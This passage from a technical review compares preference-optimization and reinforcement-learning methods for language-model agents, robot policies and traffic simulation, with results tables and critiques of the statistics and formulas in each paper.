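| ETO (whole trajectories) | 92.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
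| GRPO (online) | 88.6 | 40.0 | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

ETO's score on the shop task has a standard deviation of 11.8 points between seeds. Two runs near 28 and one near 7 would produce that figure, so at least one run probably went badly wrong. Chen and Yuille attribute this to the high variance of learning from full trajectories. But with models of two and four billion parameters, ETO's standard deviation on the same task was about 2 points, and both smaller models scored higher than the larger one. Agentic-DPO also varied widely on web pages, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points for the four-billion-parameter model.

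The ablations used the tool-use benchmark, in its normal form and with altered prompts and tool descriptions:

| Version | Qwen 2B, normal | Qwen 2B, altered | Gemma 4B, normal | Gemma 4B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with rewriting | 83.4 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 72.8 |
| Without rewriting | 88.0 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 64.0 |
| Without the anchor | 72.5 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 58.1 |
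| Without initial SFT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without initial SFT, the models wrote nothing that the program could parse. Preference training started from SFT with rewriting, and without the anchor both models ended about ten points below that starting point. The preference term alone therefore made a good policy worse, though less than in the PREFINE experiment. These comparisons were between single actions in a shared state, so shortening the comparison doesn't remove the need for an anchor.

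The preference term's contribution is harder to determine when the anchor is present. At the first update, its coefficient is at most 0.004, compared with 0.5 for the anchor, and for a 25-token action it is 1/625 of the anchor's. Chen and Yuille also prove that if the rejected action were a random sample from the model, the two terms would initially push the model in exactly the same direction. Using the most probable mistake instead changes the preference term's direction, but its push is still small. Continuing SFT with rewriting for the same number of updates would show whether the 18-point gain on the shop task came from the comparisons or from further supervised training.

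The benefit for altered prompts is also uncertain, because the paper scores the smaller model trained by SFT with rewriting at 81.1 in the main results but at about 61 in a breakdown by type of alteration.

### Stages of a robot's movement

Robot tasks often have natural stages. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) divides picking up and placing an object into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. Simple rules detect the boundaries between stages, for example by checking whether the gripper has touched the object or lifted it above a certain height. Each stage also has a cost, such as the average distance between the gripper and the object while reaching.

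Their offline method compares the matching stages of a successful and a failed attempt, provided that both completed the stage before. For $K$ stages, the loss on a pair is

$$-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[q_k^w-q_k^l+\lambda(c_k^l-c_k^w)\big]\Big),$$

where $q_k$ is the average log-ratio over the steps of stage $k$, and $c_k$ is the cost of that stage. The whole-trajectory baseline, GRAPE, averages the log-ratio over all steps and has no cost term.

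Splitting the average by stage gives short stages more influence. If a 60-step attempt includes a six-step grasp, the grasp has a tenth of the weight in the whole-trajectory loss but a quarter in a loss with four stages. Since grasping is one of the harder parts, this could help training even if the comparisons were no more accurate.

Xu and colleagues say that the cost term directs training towards the stages where the two attempts differ most. But the costs don't depend on the network's parameters, so they only change how strongly each stage counts. If the winner's stage was clearly better and the cost term adds 2 inside $\sigma$, the stage's initial weight is 0.12 instead of 0.5. If the winner's stage was worse by the same amount, its weight is 0.88. As printed, the formula gives most weight to the stages where the winner did worse than the loser. In the drawer example, attempt A's fumbled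 grasp would count as better than attempt B's clean one, and the cost term would strengthen this error.

The stage method nevertheless beat GRAPE in all four comparisons. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained robot models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on two simulated benchmarks with four tasks each, using 50 fixed pairs per task. These are the average success rates in percent:

| Model and benchmark | SFT | GRAPE (whole trajectories) | Stages |
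|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7 | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1 | 53.6 | 60.5 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 27.7 |

More than two thirds of OpenVLA's advantage over GRAPE on SimplerEnv came from one task, stacking a green block on a yellow one, where the success rate rose from 22.7% to 43.7%. Stacking requires precise placement, and Xu and colleagues found the largest improvements in the grasping and placing stages.

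The reported score for each preference method comes from its best checkpoint, out of one evaluated every 1,000 updates over 50,000 updates. If a task's true success rate stayed at 50% throughout, the highest of 50 scores from 300 episodes each would be six or seven points too high. The difference between the two methods is more trustworthy than either one's gain over SFT, because both scores were chosen from the same number of checkpoints. GRAPE lowered π0.5's scores even at its best checkpoint.

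The paper's headline success rates, 98.0% on SimplerEnv and 96.4% on ManiSkill3, come mainly from a later stage of online training with PPO. Here the stages provide a reward for progress,

$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t),$$

where $\Phi$ measures how far the robot has got within its current stage. Because the policy gains $\Phi$ on the way forward and loses it on the way back, it cannot collect extra reward by moving back and forth. With this reward, PPO after SFT averaged 93.4% with OpenVLA on ManiSkill3, against 70.5% for an earlier online method. On SimplerEnv, where the earlier method had already reached 92.5%, it averaged 94.6%.

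### Actions that a robot cannot take back

Comparing two actions in the same state is simple for a language model, which can generate several without carrying any out. A robot that has knocked over a cup cannot return to the moment before and try another action. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, therefore use no pairs. A person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. The method labels the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable, and the person's corrections and the robot's other actions as desirable.

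For an action with log-ratio $\ell$, the loss is

$$-\lambda_D\,\sigma(\ell-z_0)\ \text{ if desirable},\qquad -\lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-\ell)\ \text{ if undesirable},$$

where $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference policy. This form comes from Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method for language models that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Since $\sigma$ is flat at both ends, training soon stops pushing on an undesirable action that has already become unlikely.

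The ten-action rule is a crude form of credit assignment. If a weak grip at step 15 leads to a slip at step 41 and the person then takes over, the actions just before the slip count as bad and the weak grip counts as good. Xia and colleagues recorded their real-robot demonstrations at 20 actions per second, and at that rate ten actions cover only half a second.

They also address a mismatch between probabilities and movements. Robot models like OpenVLA turn each continuous movement into a token, as a language model does with words. Suppose the tokens stand for movements in steps of 1 mm and the correct movement is 30 mm. Choosing 31 mm would hardly matter, but 90 mm could ruin the attempt. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, regardless of how far away the alternatives are.

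Xia and colleagues compensate by changing the weights. They decode the model's predicted movement, measure its distance from the recorded one, and divide by the total distance in the batch to get $w$. They then set

$$\lambda_D=1-e^{-\beta_D w},\qquad \lambda_U=e^{-\beta_U w}.$$

A good action gets more weight when the model's prediction is far from it, and a bad action gets more weight when the prediction is close to it.

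The main experiments used OpenVLA on simulated assembly, stacking and coffee-making tasks, with 50 supervised attempts per task. A further experiment adapted the policy to scenes with altered positions, backgrounds or textures, then tested it on the original tasks again. These are the average success rates in percent:

| Method | Four original tasks | Altered scenes | Original tasks after adapting |
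|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5 | 21.3 | 39.3 |
| Copying demonstrations and new attempts | 39.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| DPO on single actions | 37.0 | 14.0 | 33.3 |
| Trajectory-wise preferences (TPO) | 41.5 | 19.3 | 35.3 |
| KTO | 44.5 | 24.0 | 39.3 |
| KTO with the new weights | 48.0 | 28.0 | 45.3 |

The paper reports an average of 43.5 for KTO on the four original tasks, but KTO's four scores average 44.5. Nearly all of the new weights' advantage on these tasks comes from coffee-making, where success rose from 48% to 60%. If each score comes from 50 trials, its standard error is about seven points, so the gaps between neighbouring rows could be due to chance.

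DPO's poor result is weak evidence about whether comparing single actions helps. The rejected actions were the policy's own predictions with random noise added, so they didn't represent the mistakes the robot actually makes.

TPO's results were mixed. It lowered the success rate of another robot model, π0-FAST, from 68% to 48% on coffee-making and from 64% to 52% on stacking. On a real robot fitting a square onto a peg, it raised the success rate from 65% to 75%, although with only 20 trials. Xia and colleagues call TPO unstable and blame the random choice of negative samples. But they report only final success rates, so a collapse during training is one of several possible explanations. Copying caused the largest drop on the original tasks after adapting, which shows that a supervised loss doesn't by itself protect old skills when the data change.

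### Pairs from one model or from two

It can also help to keep whole trajectories but change where they come from. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) trained a small model that had already learned to imitate recorded traffic. The model simulates up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians for eight seconds. For each recorded scene, they drew 64 samples from the model, ranked them by how closely they resembled what really happened, and paired the 16 closest with the 16 furthest.

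The ranking compares each sample with the recording on features such as collisions, distance from the edge of the road, clearance from other road users, control effort and speed. For each road user, it matches moments in the sample to moments in the recording to minimize the total difference, so a car that brakes slightly late can still count as close to the recording. The loss is CPL with a reference policy, applied to complete eight-second samples. The pairs stay fixed during training.

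This setting suits a trajectory-level loss unusually well. Both samples in a pair start from the same scene and have the same duration. The model itself generates the movement of every road user, so it controls the outcome about as much as a language model controls its text.

| Training after imitation | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.721 |
| Recording preferred to the model's sample | 0.720 |
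| Copying the 32 closest samples | 0.723 |
| Closest samples preferred to furthest, by position only | 0.714 |
| Closest samples preferred to furthest, by all features | 0.739 |

Training the model to prefer recordings to its own samples did not improve it. The model already assigned the recordings a much higher likelihood, and training mainly widened that gap. Afterwards, it assigned the higher likelihood to whichever of two samples was closer to the recording only 52% of the time, which is near chance, compared with 84% after training on its own ranked samples. This is an example of the danger of copying an expert's habits, described earlier.

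Pairing expert trajectories with the model's own can still be useful. ETO does this, and it beat SFT by about three points in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Agentic-DPO compares two actions that share a state and a format, so the difference between them is more likely to be the decision itself.

Training on the ranked samples made the preferred ones more likely and the others less likely, so there was no likelihood displacement. Training the model to copy only the closest samples raised the likelihood of both groups, presumably because the two groups came from the same model and were similar. However, the realism score uses the same features as the ranking, which gives this ranking an advantage over one based on position alone.

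The amount of data mattered a great deal. With one pair for every two scenes, the model became less realistic as it moved away from the reference policy. With more pairs, moving the same distance improved realism, although moving further eventually reduced it. Tian and Goel attribute this to over-optimisation, in which the model exploits gaps in an incomplete set of preferences. The result also fits the earlier calculation, in which chance differences between winners and losers outweigh the useful signal in a small dataset.

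### Too little evidence for each step

Assigning credit more finely requires enough attempts to support it. Li, Zhou and colleagues study this in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026), using online reinforcement learning without preference pairs. They start from GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that finds states shared by several attempts. For each shared state, GiGPO applies GRPO's advantage formula to only the attempts that reached it, and credits the resulting advantage to the action taken there.

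In their example, eight attempts pass through the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. One takes action B and also succeeds. The average success rate is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a score of +0.38 and the failure a score of −2.65. The scores add up to −0.38 for A and +0.38 for B, so the update favours B over A based on one lucky attempt.

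Li and colleagues call this a bias, but in the example it looks more like noise. If B's only attempt had failed, it would have received −1.73. If B succeeds half the time, the average of these two cases is negative, which discourages B. Any single update can still be in the wrong direction, and the problem grows during training because a good policy tries the alternatives less and less often. The share of repeated states with such uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28%.

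Their method, ECPO, makes two corrections. It first pulls each action's average return $\bar G_a$ towards the average for the state, $\mu$:

$$\tilde\mu_a=\frac{n_a\bar G_a+\kappa\mu}{n_a+\kappa},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of attempts that took the action and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the pull. It then subtracts $\mu$, divides by the spread between actions, and multiplies by a weight that is at most

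$$\frac{\text{variance between actions}}{\text{variance between actions}+\text{variance within actions}} .$$

In the example, the pull alone wouldn't help, because dividing by the spread between actions magnifies whatever difference remains. B would still get a credit between +1 and +1.4 for any value of $\kappa$. The weight reduces that credit to less than 0.03, because only about 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between the two actions.

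Compared with GiGPO, ECPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent by 5.2 points on household tasks and 7.3 points on shopping. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, the gains were 1.1 and 2.3 points. The reward also fluctuated less late in training, with a standard deviation of 0.56 instead of 0.75. This suggests that step-level credit, a common remedy for instability, can also cause it when the credit is noisy.

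Offline comparisons have the same weakness when their labels depend on only a few attempts. Suppose action A succeeds six times in seven and action B succeeds half the time. If a program tries each action once and keeps only the pairs with different results, one label in seven will favour B. With five attempts for each action, that falls to about one label in 18.

### What the comparisons cost

The methods get their labels in very different ways, and several of them need the ability to restart a task from the middle.

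| Method | What it compares | Source of the labels | Acting or sampling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Whole trajectories | Final score | An attempt at each expert's task |
| IPR | Continuations from a step | Final score | Restarts at every step of the expert's recording |
| HPL | Trajectories, continuations and groups | Expert recordings and final scores | As for IPR, plus five continuations per group |
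| Agentic-DPO | Single actions | Expert recordings | Proposed actions only |
| STARE-VLA, offline part | Stages | Final result and position rules | 50 pairs of attempts per task |
| Action Preference Optimization | Single actions, without pairs | A person taking over | 20 to 50 supervised attempts per task |
| Traffic model | Eight-second samples | Closeness to a recording | 64 samples per scene |
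| ECPO | Actions in repeated states | Final score | New attempts throughout training |

Gao and colleagues measured how many language model calls and how much time it took to generate training data for their smaller model on the household tasks. ETO's data took about 30,000 calls and just over an hour. IPR's took 750,000 calls and more than six hours, although it scored only 0.06 points higher on average. HPL's groups needed about 200,000 calls. If its other pairs took as many calls as they did for ETO and IPR, the full method needs about a million calls to gain four points.

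On the shop task, each Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while each GRPO step took 13.6 times as long. But Agentic-DPO trains the model only in states that the expert visited or in altered histories built from them, so the model cannot learn where its own mistakes would lead.

The position rules in STARE-VLA are easy to apply in a simulator, which tracks every object's position. A real robot would need sensors that reliably detect the same events. Xia and colleagues' method doesn't need such sensors or restarts, but it requires a person's continuous attention.
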